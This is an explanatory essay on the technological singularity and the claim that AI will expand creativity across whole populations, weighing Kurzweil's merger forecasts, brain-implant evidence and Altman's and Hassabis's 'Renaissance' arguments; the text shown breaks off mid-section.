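# The Technological Singularity and the Claim That AI Can Expand Human Creativity Across Whole Populations

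## What a technological singularity is, and what the claim about creativity says

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or steer. Mathematicians and science-fiction authors took up the idea first, and philosophers, engineers and company heads followed. Some of them expect a catastrophe, and many critics expect no singularity at all. Several of the idea's popularisers hope that AI will make whole populations more creative, as well as a gifted few. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who did much to popularise the idea, expects this to happen as people join their brains to machines. Others, including Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, hope it will come from cheap tools that let almost anyone write, compose, design or do research.

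"Singularity" has at least three meanings in this literature and "creativity" has about as many, so people who seem to disagree about whether AI can expand creativity across whole populations are often answering different questions.

### From an obituary to a bestseller

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing and who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote the obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

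Later writers have relied heavily on this one sentence. It is Ulam's paraphrase, it gives no date for the conversation, and it does not mention intelligent machines. In a covering letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) admitted that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. The phrase "essential singularity" also has a technical meaning in mathematics, where it refers to a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. It is not known whether Ulam intended that meaning. In the memoir's preceding sentence, which is less famous but closer to the subject of creativity, von Neumann worries that people may stop valuing abstract science and that "the present curiosities in science may cease".

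In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for a singularity. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000, and described it as the last invention people would ever need to make. He declined to make forecasts about the machines that would come later, writing "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He wrote that the computers of his day were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but that "man has the advantage in imagination".

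Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, put the name and the mechanism together, first in a 1983 magazine article and then in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. He described four ways it could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People themselves might also become superhuman, either through close links with computers or through biological improvements to the brain.

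Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and thought that without it the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. In the same paper, Vinge wanted researchers to develop a "symbiosis in art" that would combine the graphic power of machines with the aesthetic sense of people. But Vinge also expected truly productive work to be done by "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity", which is close to the opposite of a whole population growing more creative.

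Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life. The same chapter contains the plainest version of the claim about creativity, that the Singularity will "vastly amplify human creativity". Two sentences later, Kurzweil adds that it will also amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations. Kurzweil presents Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's own statement and takes it to mean that progress is exponential, multiplying by a constant factor in each period. Ulam's words were "ever accelerating", which also describes many curves that are not exponential.

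### Three meanings, and the one that can reach infinity

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who complained of seeing these ideas "mashed up into Singularity paste", sorted them into three schools of thought.

An intelligence explosion is Good's feedback loop. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. Whether the chain continues depends on how many further improvements of similar size each improvement makes possible. If the average is 0.9, the chain stops after about ten improvements in total. If it is above one, the chain keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit.

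The event-horizon school, named after the boundary of a black hole, claims that the future is unpredictable once minds greater than ours arrive. Yudkowsky credits this claim to Vinge and regards it as the original meaning of the term. The school argues that to know where Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, will move, you must play chess as well as Deep Blue does, and that nobody can say what greater minds would do for the same reason. The chess example only partly supports this conclusion, because a weak player who cannot predict the moves can still predict who will win. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, a later lecture to computing professionals, Vinge (2005) more mildly described what comes after the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable" than earlier advances, which leaves room for some knowledge.

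Kurzweil's school of thought, accelerating change, holds that technological progress speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, and that it follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Kurzweil estimates that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade. By that estimate, the whole twentieth century achieved about as much as twenty years would at the pace of the year 2000, and the twenty-first will achieve about a thousand times more than the twentieth.

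These ideas support one another in their moderate forms, but Yudkowsky points out that their strong forms conflict. Extending today's computing trends to 2099 means predicting how a world full of superhuman minds will behave, which the event-horizon school considers impossible. It also means assuming that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds take over the research, which the intelligence-explosion school denies.

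The name suggests infinity, since in mathematics a singularity is typically a point where a quantity grows past every finite value, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Of the three ideas only the intelligence explosion can produce such a quantity in finite time, and then only with an added assumption about speed. The philosopher David Chalmers spells out the case. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supposes that a machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The successor does its two years of work in one calendar year. The next machine needs six months, the one after that three months, and so on. The calendar times add up as follows:

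2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many generations fit into those four years, so both speed and intelligence pass every finite level before they end. After *t* years the machines run at roughly 4/(4 − *t*) times their original speed, which is the 1/x curve again. If speed did not double but everything else stayed the same, Good's loop would continue, but nothing would become infinite. Each generation would take two calendar years, so twenty years would bring ten generations, and the last machine would be 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.6 times, as intelligent as the first.

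Chalmers does not think the infinite version is possible, because the known laws of physics set limits. There is still reason to expect that machines could go far beyond human ability before reaching those limits. He therefore treats the intelligence explosion, whether or not it is infinite, as the core meaning of "singularity."

The event horizon is a limit on what people can foresee and involves no growing quantity. Accelerating change does involve growth, but an exponential curve has a finite value on every date. A rate that doubles each decade, for example, is 1,024 times as fast after a century. Kurzweil accepts this in the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he writes that his Singularity "does not achieve infinite levels" of anything measurable and estimates the capacity of the universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. Other fields have models in which a quantity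 does reach infinity on a definite date, but according to the blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011), they have made "virtually no inroads" among people who think about a technological singularity.

The choice of meaning matters for the hope about creativity, because "people will be more creative after the singularity" is a forecast about what lies beyond the event horizon. Someone who holds the strong event-horizon view cannot consistently make that forecast. Kurzweil argues in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that physicists can infer what happens inside a black hole without seeing into it, and that people can likewise say meaningful things about the world after the singularity. That may be so, but physicists reason from tested laws, and nobody has a comparable theory of what superhuman minds would do or of what people would do alongside them.

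### What counts as creative

Psychologists mostly agree that a creative product is, by definition, both new and valuable in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scholars often find this idea in Immanuel Kant, who remarked that "there can be original nonsense". The definition excludes a page of random letters, which is worthless, and a faithful copy of a good poem, which is not new.

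Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, describe how hard researchers have found it to combine the two parts of the definition into one score. Suppose that judges give a piece of nonsense ten points for originality and none for value. Adding the points gives it a score of ten, while multiplying them gives it zero, so two laboratories could look at the same work and disagree about whether an AI tool had helped. Simonton (2015), a psychologist who studies genius, would split novelty into originality and surprise, and also asks who makes the assessment. That question matters a good deal here because paid raters in an experiment, buyers in a shop and critics a century later may well disagree.

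Researchers also distinguish everyday creativity, which they call "little-c," from "Big-C" creativity, the eminent kind that changes a field. The textbook chapter *Thinking and Intelligence* gives examples ranging from how a person decorates a home to a new way of understanding how a cell works. A claim that AI will make billions of people more creative could be true for everyday activities like decorating a home but not for advances in cell biology.

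The philosopher Margaret Boden drew a separate distinction based on whom an idea is new to. She calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Unless somebody had fed her the parts of the image, it would be odd to deny that she had been imaginative, even though Shakespeare had the idea first. This distinction differs from the one between everyday and eminent creativity, since a home cook may invent a dish that no one has ever made and it is still a small, domestic achievement. AI could produce many more psychologically creative ideas than historically creative ones. If a tool led a million people to the same clever image, each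 of them might have an idea that was new to them, while the world gained one idea at most.

Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, attribute much of the dispute over AI and culture to a confusion between novelty and diversity. Novelty is how far a single work departs from what came before, while diversity is how much the works in a set differ from one another.

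A toy example shows how novelty and diversity can move in opposite directions. Suppose works lie on a line, with everything that already exists at zero, and four people working alone produce works at −2, −1, 1 and 2. Their novelty, measured as average distance from existing work, is 1.5. Their diversity, measured as the average distance between any two of them, is about 2.3. If all four people then use the same AI tool and produce works at 5, 5, 5 and 6, average novelty rises to 5.25 while diversity falls to 0.5. Each new work is more novel than any of the works made without the tool, but the four are much closer together. Real works do not lie on a line, and Youngblood and colleagues warn that the field still lacks agreed ways to measure either property across a population.

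### The claim in four steps

With these distinctions in hand, the optimistic claim comes apart into four steps:

1. AI keeps improving fast.
2. The tools reach most people.
3. The tools make each user more creative.
4. Those gains add up to more good new work for civilisation.

Each of these claims needs different evidence. Records of what AI systems can do and how quickly AI research moves are evidence about the pace of improvement. Surveys and prices can show who has the tools and who uses them. To find out whether a tool makes its users more creative, researchers need to compare people who have it with similar people who do not, and specify which kind of creativity they are measuring. Whether individual gains add up across a population is the hardest to test, because researchers must look at the whole pool of work, including how varied it is and whether anyone can find the good parts.

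The last two steps should be kept separate, because a population of more creative people may not produce a more creative culture. Youngblood and colleagues report a study of book publishing by the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, in which books written with AI help went from almost none of the new releases in 2022 to more than half in 2025. New releases on Amazon roughly tripled and their average quality fell. But there were so many more moderately good books that the estimated value to readers, beyond what they paid, rose by about 7 per cent. The fall in average quality does not settle whether AI helped individual writers, since people who would otherwise have published nothing may have pulled the average down while doing better than they could have alone.

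The first step is also more independent of the others than talk of a singularity suggests. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, existing music tools could still spread to nearly every household over the next twenty years. People with no training could learn to use them to make songs they would never have written unaided, and if those people kept their different tastes, the world would end up with more good songs of more kinds. This could happen without an intelligence explosion or anything beyond the reach of ordinary forecasting. If one company's AI systems instead spent two years redesigning themselves and overtook the best humans at every kind of intellectual work, that would be a singularity in Good's sense. Those systems might release millions of songs better than any person can write, but if the company kept the tools to itself and the public was happy to listen, nobody would become more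 creative.

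## Kurzweil's case that people will merge with AI and become more creative

Kurzweil expects people to merge with creative machines rather than become their audience. He set out this case in *The Singularity Is Near* and updated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He argues that computing is getting exponentially cheaper, and predicts that by 2029 an AI will pass for a human in a demanding text conversation. During the 2030s, he expects tiny devices to connect the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, to artificial layers that run in the cloud. Those layers would improve as fast as computers do, and by 2045 they would have expanded human intelligence by a factor of millions.

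In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil grants that human intelligence is sometimes highly creative, but he calls much human thought "derivative, petty, and circumscribed" and sees plenty of room for improvement. According to a Hungarian report of September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, he still expects the 2029 milestone and a millionfold gain in human intelligence by 2045.

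### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's whole argument depends on computing getting cheaper. His law of accelerating returns holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because engineers use each generation to design the next. Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, is only one part of this longer trend. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, they turned to transistors, and computing kept getting cheaper. Some critics ask why razors, which went from one blade to two to four, don't now have eight. Kurzweil (2010) replies in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that the law covers only information technologies, and razors are not among them.

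An appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), contains a small model of the law. Let *W* be the world's knowledge about building computers, and *V* the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

He also assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, since people use computers to find things out:

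dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows in proportion to how much of it there already is. The solution is an exponential, where W₀ is the knowledge at the start:

W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t)

Knowledge and computing power then double together at regular intervals. If c₁c₂ is 0.35 per year, for example, they double about every two years.

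Kurzweil's data for the twentieth century do not show regular intervals. By his count, computing power doubled every three years early in the century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. His explanation is that a growing economy spent more and more on computers. He therefore adds a quantity *N*, the resources that people devote to computing, which grows exponentially by itself: N = c₃ exp(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both computing power and resources:

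dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) W

The growth rate used to be constant and is now an exponential too. The solution has one exponential inside another, with a constant *A* that depends on the starting point:

W = A exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t)]

Suppose resources double every decade and knowledge doubles five times in the first decade. Knowledge will then double ten times in the second decade and twenty times in the third, so its growth in each decade is enormous but finite: a factor of 32, then about 1,000, then about a million.

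A small change to the model does make knowledge become infinite. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that both the number of computers and the power of each one grow in proportion to knowledge, *W*, so total computing power is proportional to W². The equation dW/dt = W² has the solution W = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at the date *T*. Kurzweil rejects this equation because matter and energy appear to be finite and because the double exponential fits his data.

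This is in tension with his statement that technology drives economic growth, which would tie *N* to *W*. By his own formulas, knowledge again reaches infinity in a finite time if its growth rate is proportional to any power of *W* greater than one. Physical limits would prevent that, but they would also eventually slow a double exponential.

### How the forecasts have fared

Kurzweil's later figures fit the single exponential better than the double one, because the doublings stopped coming faster. He wrote in 2024 that, adjusted for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or one every sixteen months. The curve he fitted in 2005 implied about 200,000-fold growth over the same period.

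In 2005, Kurzweil also projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023, his estimate then for a human brain. *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*, a collection of passages readers chose from his 2024 book, gives the actual 2023 figure as up to 130 trillion, a little over 1 per cent of the forecast. Kurzweil can still say that $1,000 bought roughly one brain's worth of computing in 2023, but only because he now estimates the brain's computation, at the level of neurons, at about 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

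Kurzweil still dates the singularity to 2045, although he has sharply lowered his forecast of computing power. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructs how he arrived at the date. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, as many as he attributes to all living human brains together. He also expected the world to spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines would have about a billion times the computing power of all those brains. In the 2024 book, he expects $1,000 to buy about 7 million brains' worth in 2053, or 7 × 10²⁰ calculations per second. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the earlier forecast, for a date several years later. The more modest promise of a millionfold gain for each person does fit the newer trend, on which a million brains' worth of computing would cost about $9,000 in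 2045.

Kurzweil has also graded his own predictions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", for a combined 86 per cent. He counted 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. In a 2017 interview with Fortune, he repeated the 86 per cent figure and named self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss.

Independent raters were much harsher. Stuart Armstrong, who studies predictions about AI, asked nine volunteers to rate 172 predictions from the same book on a five-point scale. In Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, 42 per cent of their ratings were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. Among a separate group of online volunteers, the figures were 30 and 57 per cent. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. The book's predictions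 for 2019 did worse still. When 34 volunteers rated them in 2020, about half of the ratings were an outright "false".

Much of the gap comes from what each side counts as a correct prediction. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. When a critic marked this false, he replied that people carry computers in their shirt pockets and wear music players as pins. He defended another prediction, that most portable computers would have no keyboard, by counting cameras and MP3 players as computers. He also argued that because he made his predictions by the decade, they should count as essentially correct if the technology arrived a few years late. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum titled its own attempt to score his predictions *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*.

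Kurzweil also complains that critics pick out his few misses. That is a fair reply to the commentator who discussed eight of the 147 predictions, but Armstrong's volunteers worked from the full list. Their percentages are flawed for a different reason, which is that easy predictions count as much as hard ones. One volunteer rated as false the prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and as true the prediction that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Together these ratings give a score of 50 per cent, even though the only bold prediction failed.

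His timing for AI itself looks much better. He has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since 1999, when many observers thought it would never happen. As late as 2018, a survey of AI experts pointed to about 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029, and it later reached 2026, earlier than Kurzweil's own date. A commenter on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil's predictions about software had done much better than those about hardware and biology. That pattern weakens the case for merging with AI, since connecting brains to the cloud depends on hardware and biology. His newest forecast is also about biology, and Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports that scientists are intrigued by it but far from convinced.

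### Why more neocortex might mean more creativity

Kurzweil expects that joining cheap computing to the brain will make people more creative by leading to new kinds of ideas. He bases this on his theory of how the neocortex works. In a 2014 talk, *Get Ready for Hybrid Thinking*, he describes the neocortex as about 300 million modules, arranged in layers, each of which can learn, remember and recognise a pattern. Some modules near the bottom respond only to the crossbar of a capital A. They signal to a module for the whole letter, which signals to a module for the word "apple". Signals also travel down, so after A, P, P and L, the word module makes the modules for E easier to trigger, and even a sloppy E is recognised. Several layers up, a module may recognise from a fabric, a voice and a perfume that Kurzweil's wife has come into the room. Ten layers above that are modules for irony, humour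 and beauty.

If this is right, getting a joke takes no special faculty, because the modules at the top work in the same way as those at the bottom and simply have more layers beneath them. Adding layers on top should then allow ideas more abstract than any that people can have now. Kurzweil told Fortune (2013) that the neocortex last expanded when *Homo sapiens* evolved, and that the added quantity made language, art, science and music possible. He expects the artificial layers to have a similar effect. An actor today can convey a character's thoughts only through words and outward expression, but Kurzweil suggests that a future work of art might put the character's raw, wordless thoughts directly into the audience's brains.

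The history of artificial neural networks, which Kurzweil tells in the 2024 book, gives the inference some support. In 1964 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt showed Kurzweil the Perceptron, a network with a single layer. It could read printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert later proved that such a network cannot even tell whether a drawing forms one connected shape. Rosenblatt thought that more layers would solve the problem, and about fifty years later, when computing had become cheap enough, they did. A single layer could not have solved it, however fast it ran. But the networks with more layers also needed huge numbers of training examples, and the added layers would have achieved nothing without them.

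The evolutionary argument is weaker, because it relies on one case in which many things changed together. The timing is also a problem, because Kurzweil dates the last growth of the neocortex to two million years ago in the 2024 book, and the oldest surviving paintings are only tens of thousands of years old. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and left far less art. A large neocortex may well be necessary for art, but something else had to develop too, perhaps richer language or groups big enough for ideas to build up over generations. Nobody has yet added working neocortex, natural or artificial, to a person and studied what that person then made.

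A millionfold gain in calculations per second would not mean a millionfold gain in creativity either. A composer with that much extra capacity could try out a million times as many melodies in an evening, but she would still need the taste to choose among them and listeners who could enjoy the result. If creativity requires value as well as novelty, and only other enhanced minds could follow the new music, her gain in creativity would depend on how many people had the same enhancement.

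### What brain implants can do in 2026

Kurzweil told Fortune that in the 2030s computers the size of blood cells would enter the brain through the bloodstream and connect it to the cloud. Today's most capable devices require surgery. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic man from Arizona, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded to connect brains to computers. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. The implant lets him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

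The connection is slow. *421 Electrodes Just Outperformed 1,024*, an article on the site Live in the Future, reports that Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes and carries 8 to 10 bits per second in human use. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Another article on the site, *Five Companies Are Racing to Wire the Human Brain*, puts ordinary speech, when transcribed, at about 40 bits per second. A healthy person would therefore do better to talk to an AI than to use the implant. Other research implants are also slower than speech or typing. Blackwell (2026) reports that a paralysed man typed 22 words a minute by imagining finger taps on a keyboard, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words. Able-bodied people of his age type about 27 words a minute on a phone.

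Paradromics, a rival company, advertises a much higher rate. Its *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second for a device with 421 electrodes, but that result comes from animals. A conference poster by Paradromics (2026) describes a benchmark in which researchers play tones and record the response of the auditory cortex. The brain responds to tones quickly and in an orderly way, but the intentions of a person searching for a word may be much harder to read. Surgeons put the company's first long-term implant into a patient in 2026, but the company had not yet shown it working when The Next Web published *Neuralink finally has a real rival* that June.

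Merging with AI would take far more than helping patients move a cursor faster. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 300,000 modules in Kurzweil's theory. These devices also mostly carry signals out of the brain. Neuralink has turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words, though Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that peer-reviewed data are still to come. Artificial layers of neocortex would also have to send signals back in, in a form that the rest of the brain could use as thought. The closest project in Neuralink's plans is an implant to restore sight. The company's *Clinical Trials* page lists the human trial as upcoming and a blind cat as the first recipient.

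Implants can already help a person create. Neuralink's second recipient, Alex, says on the same page that he was very creative before his accident and that the implant lets him "push the boundaries of what I can create". Neuralink chose this testimonial, but there is little reason to doubt it, since a man who cannot use his hands gains a great deal from controlling a computer. However, the implant gave him access to tools, so his experience is weak evidence about whether one could make someone more imaginative than they were before.

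Healthy people also have less reason to accept the risks of implants. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that studies have followed few patients and that long-term monitoring is incomplete, and he warns against treating any type of implant as generally safe. Kurzweil already calls smartphones "brain extenders", and Altman has described a slow merge that needs no surgery. If using a phone counts as merging, the merger has begun, but the argument for it is then hard to distinguish from the hope that cheap tools will make people creative.

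### Whose ideas they would be

Suppose engineers overcome all of this, and a composer with a cloud neocortex writes a great symphony. Kurzweil expects the artificial part of a merged mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part as soon as the connection works. Her brain would then have done less than a thousandth of the computing involved in composing the symphony.

Kurzweil would say that she wrote it, because the AI would have become an extension of her. He thinks of a person as a pattern. In a radio interview that WFDD carried, he said that memories, skills and personality consist of the patterns in the 300 million modules. The material can change while the pattern stays. About half of a neuron's mitochondria, which supply its energy, turn over in a month, and Kurzweil estimates that the brain replaces almost all of its matter within a few months. He compares this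 to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank.

Kurzweil has a better argument in his account of the neocortex. In the 2014 talk, he says that the older parts of the brain supply basic drives and the neocortex transforms them, so a drive for conquest may become a poem. The neocortex makes up about 80 per cent of the brain, yet we still credit the person with writing the poem. If artificial layers turned a composer's wishes into symphonies, we might credit her with the symphonies for the same reason.

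But a person's neocortex learns from that person's own life, and artificial layers might not. If the layers start out empty, they have to learn from the composer's experience, which builds up no faster than anyone else's. The music would clearly be hers, but she might wait years for the benefit. If the layers are already trained, she benefits at once, but she also takes on skills and tastes that other people gave them.

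If two composers exchanged their trained layers and each kept writing in her own style, the layers would be closer to instruments, such as a very good piano. If their styles moved with the layers, it would be hard to deny that the layers had been doing the composing. Layers that had learned beside one composer for twenty years would be much easier to consider part of her than layers she had rented the week before.

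## The case that cheap AI tools will let most people create

Most people who expect AI to spread creativity see no need for implants. Their argument, called the Renaissance case here, is that many people have ideas for songs, films, games or inventions but lack the skill, money, time or collaborators to carry them out. They expect AI to reduce these barriers, so that more people make things and each tries more ideas. Altman has done the most to popularise the comparison with the Renaissance, the period from about the fourteenth to the sixteenth century when art and learning flourished in Europe.

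### The cost of carrying out an idea

Ada Palmer, a historian at the University of Chicago, sees the effect of these costs in her classroom. In *We are an information revolution species*, Palmer (2023) writes that her students often ask to write a screenplay, or to describe a video game set in the period they are studying. She thinks they want to make the film or game itself, which until now only a studio could do. She expected that within five years a Shakespeare class could direct three versions of a scene instead of writing a final essay, with AI producing the video and varying the sets and costumes.

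Suppose a thousand people each have an idea for a short film, each film would cost £20,000 to make, and ten people can raise the money. If AI cuts the cost to £20, perhaps nine hundred will go ahead. The quality of the 890 extra films depends on why their makers couldn't raise £20,000. If most had ideas too weak to attract backers, most of the extra films will be weak. If most lacked money or connections, the extra films should be about as good as the first ten, since there is little reason to think rich people have better ideas for films.

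The old price surely did some of both, but the number of good films can rise even if average quality falls sharply. If only one in twenty of the extra films is good, that still adds about 44 good films. Reimers and Waldfogel found this pattern in book publishing.

Cheap tools also let one person try more ideas. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, emphasizes this benefit in an interview that 新浪网's *AI越强，人类创造力反而越值钱* (2026) reports in Chinese. He says good creators will be able to explore more ideas and see which are worth pursuing before they commit much time and money. The article gives the example of a director with ten ways to shoot a scene, who would once have needed actors, locations and equipment to try them all.

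If each of the ten ways has a one-in-ten chance of working, a director who can afford to try only one has a 10 per cent chance of a good scene. With ten cheap mock-ups, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The director must still recognise which mock-up works, because choosing at random would bring the chance back down to 10 per cent. The ideas must also differ from one another, because ten versions of one idea will tend to succeed or fail together, making the gain much smaller.

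Faster tools can increase a person's output only up to a limit. A student might spend 200 hours on a short film, 20 deciding what it should be and 180 shooting and editing. If AI cuts the 180 hours to two, she finishes in 22 hours and can make about nine films in the time one used to take. Even if shooting and editing took no time, she could make only ten, because she would still need 20 hours to decide what each film should be.

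Collaborators may be the hardest thing for a beginner to find. A game usually needs a programmer, an artist and a composer, and someone with an idea but no reputation will struggle to recruit all three. In *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Sanders (2026) reports that Altman points to start-ups with two or three founders and a large fleet of AI agents, which he says nobody could have run at that scale a year earlier.

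### How Altman came to promise a Renaissance

Altman began with a modest version of the argument in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he published on his blog in June 2025. "A lot more people will be able to create software, and art," he wrote. He added that the world wants much more of both, and that experts would probably remain much better than novices as long as they embraced the new tools.

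In the same essay, Altman writes that intelligence and energy, by which he means ideas and the ability to make them happen, have long been the fundamental limits on human progress. He expects both to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Robots would build more robots, chip factories and data centres, and the price of intelligence would fall towards the price of the electricity used to produce it. He says the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand such queries costs about five cents.

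The modest claim could come true if today's tools merely got cheaper and easier to use. The larger claim requires machines to take over whole supply chains and much of scientific research, which is close to what most writers mean by a singularity.

Altman has been inconsistent about whether the singularity has arrived. He opens the 2025 essay with the statement that "we are past the event horizon". In July 2026, he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", Fortune (2026) reported. In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, released on 6 December 2026, he said that the world was "on the eve of the singularity". Taken literally, the December statement places in the future what he had said in July was already happening. He seems to use the word for a stretch of very rapid change with no sharp beginning, and he writes in the essay that the singularity happens "bit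 by bit".

Sam Altman began referring to the Renaissance in his speeches in September 2026. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that AI could be more like "a new renaissance of creativity and discovery" or more like an industrial revolution of upheaval, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. A Chinese summary of the speech, 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), adds that he wanted AI to give people more power to act in a complicated world, not turn them into cogs, and that he said there are many things AI should not automate.

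Six days later, at OpenAI's developer conference, DevDay, he said that people often call AI a new Industrial Revolution and that he finds the comparison rather unpleasant (CNN Chile, *CEO de OpenAI defiende que la IA impulsará un nuevo Renacimiento*, 2026). He had changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, since the 2025 essay, which cited the way jobs changed after the Industrial Revolution as a reason for optimism. He closed the speech by saying that the future could be more like a Renaissance "if we get this right" (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026). In early December he again spoke of a "new Renaissance", this time in connection with models that discover new science (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'*, 2026).

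Altman explained the comparison most fully in the a16z interview, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026). When one of the hosts suggested the Industrial Revolution as the best guide to what is coming, Altman recommended reading about the Renaissance as well. He described it as a time of scientific progress when people combined old ideas with new ones, opened up many fields at once and came to see their own abilities differently. He thought people who lived through the Industrial Revolution were glad of the material gains, but that long factory shifts and mindless work made their days feel less human. In another translation, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he again makes the forecast conditional on all going well.

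Altman therefore uses the Renaissance mainly to describe how he expects life to feel and people to spend their time. He expects AI to make society much richer, but he complains that the AI industry has in effect offered people wealth in exchange for their freedom and their say in the future, an arrangement he compares to the life of a happy pet.

He also told the hosts that he could not confidently predict what would happen in 2029, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of how the next few decades will feel. In the same conversation, he called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, partly so that people can keep making good predictions.

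His evidence that most people can benefit is that AI is easy to use. He says a child or an 85-year-old trying ChatGPT's voice mode for the first time will soon do something impressive. That is probably true, and it sets AI apart from the violin or a programming language. But a good first session doesn't establish a habit of making things, and Altman himself has described how slowly habits change. In an August interview summarised in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he admitted that after GPT-4's release in 2023 he had expected rapid upheaval in the software industry and had underestimated human and economic inertia. Although he has Codex, OpenAI's own agent, he still opens his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list much as he did twenty years ago.

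### Hassabis, Hoffman and Diamandis

Hassabis hopes AI will bring "a new renaissance", with science and art coming together again in a golden age of discovery. His boldest forecast is about a small group, the best scientists and artists, who he suggests might produce ten times as much over the next decade and reach a standard that was previously impossible. He also warns that the same tools can turn out masses of mediocre work, or "AI slop", made only to catch people's attention.

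AI could help everyone create more, but if the top artists' output rose tenfold and everyone else's rose less, the top artists would make a larger share of the work. Suppose a hundred artists start with equal output, then ten of them multiply theirs by ten while the other ninety double theirs. The top ten would go from making a tenth of all the work to making more than a third.

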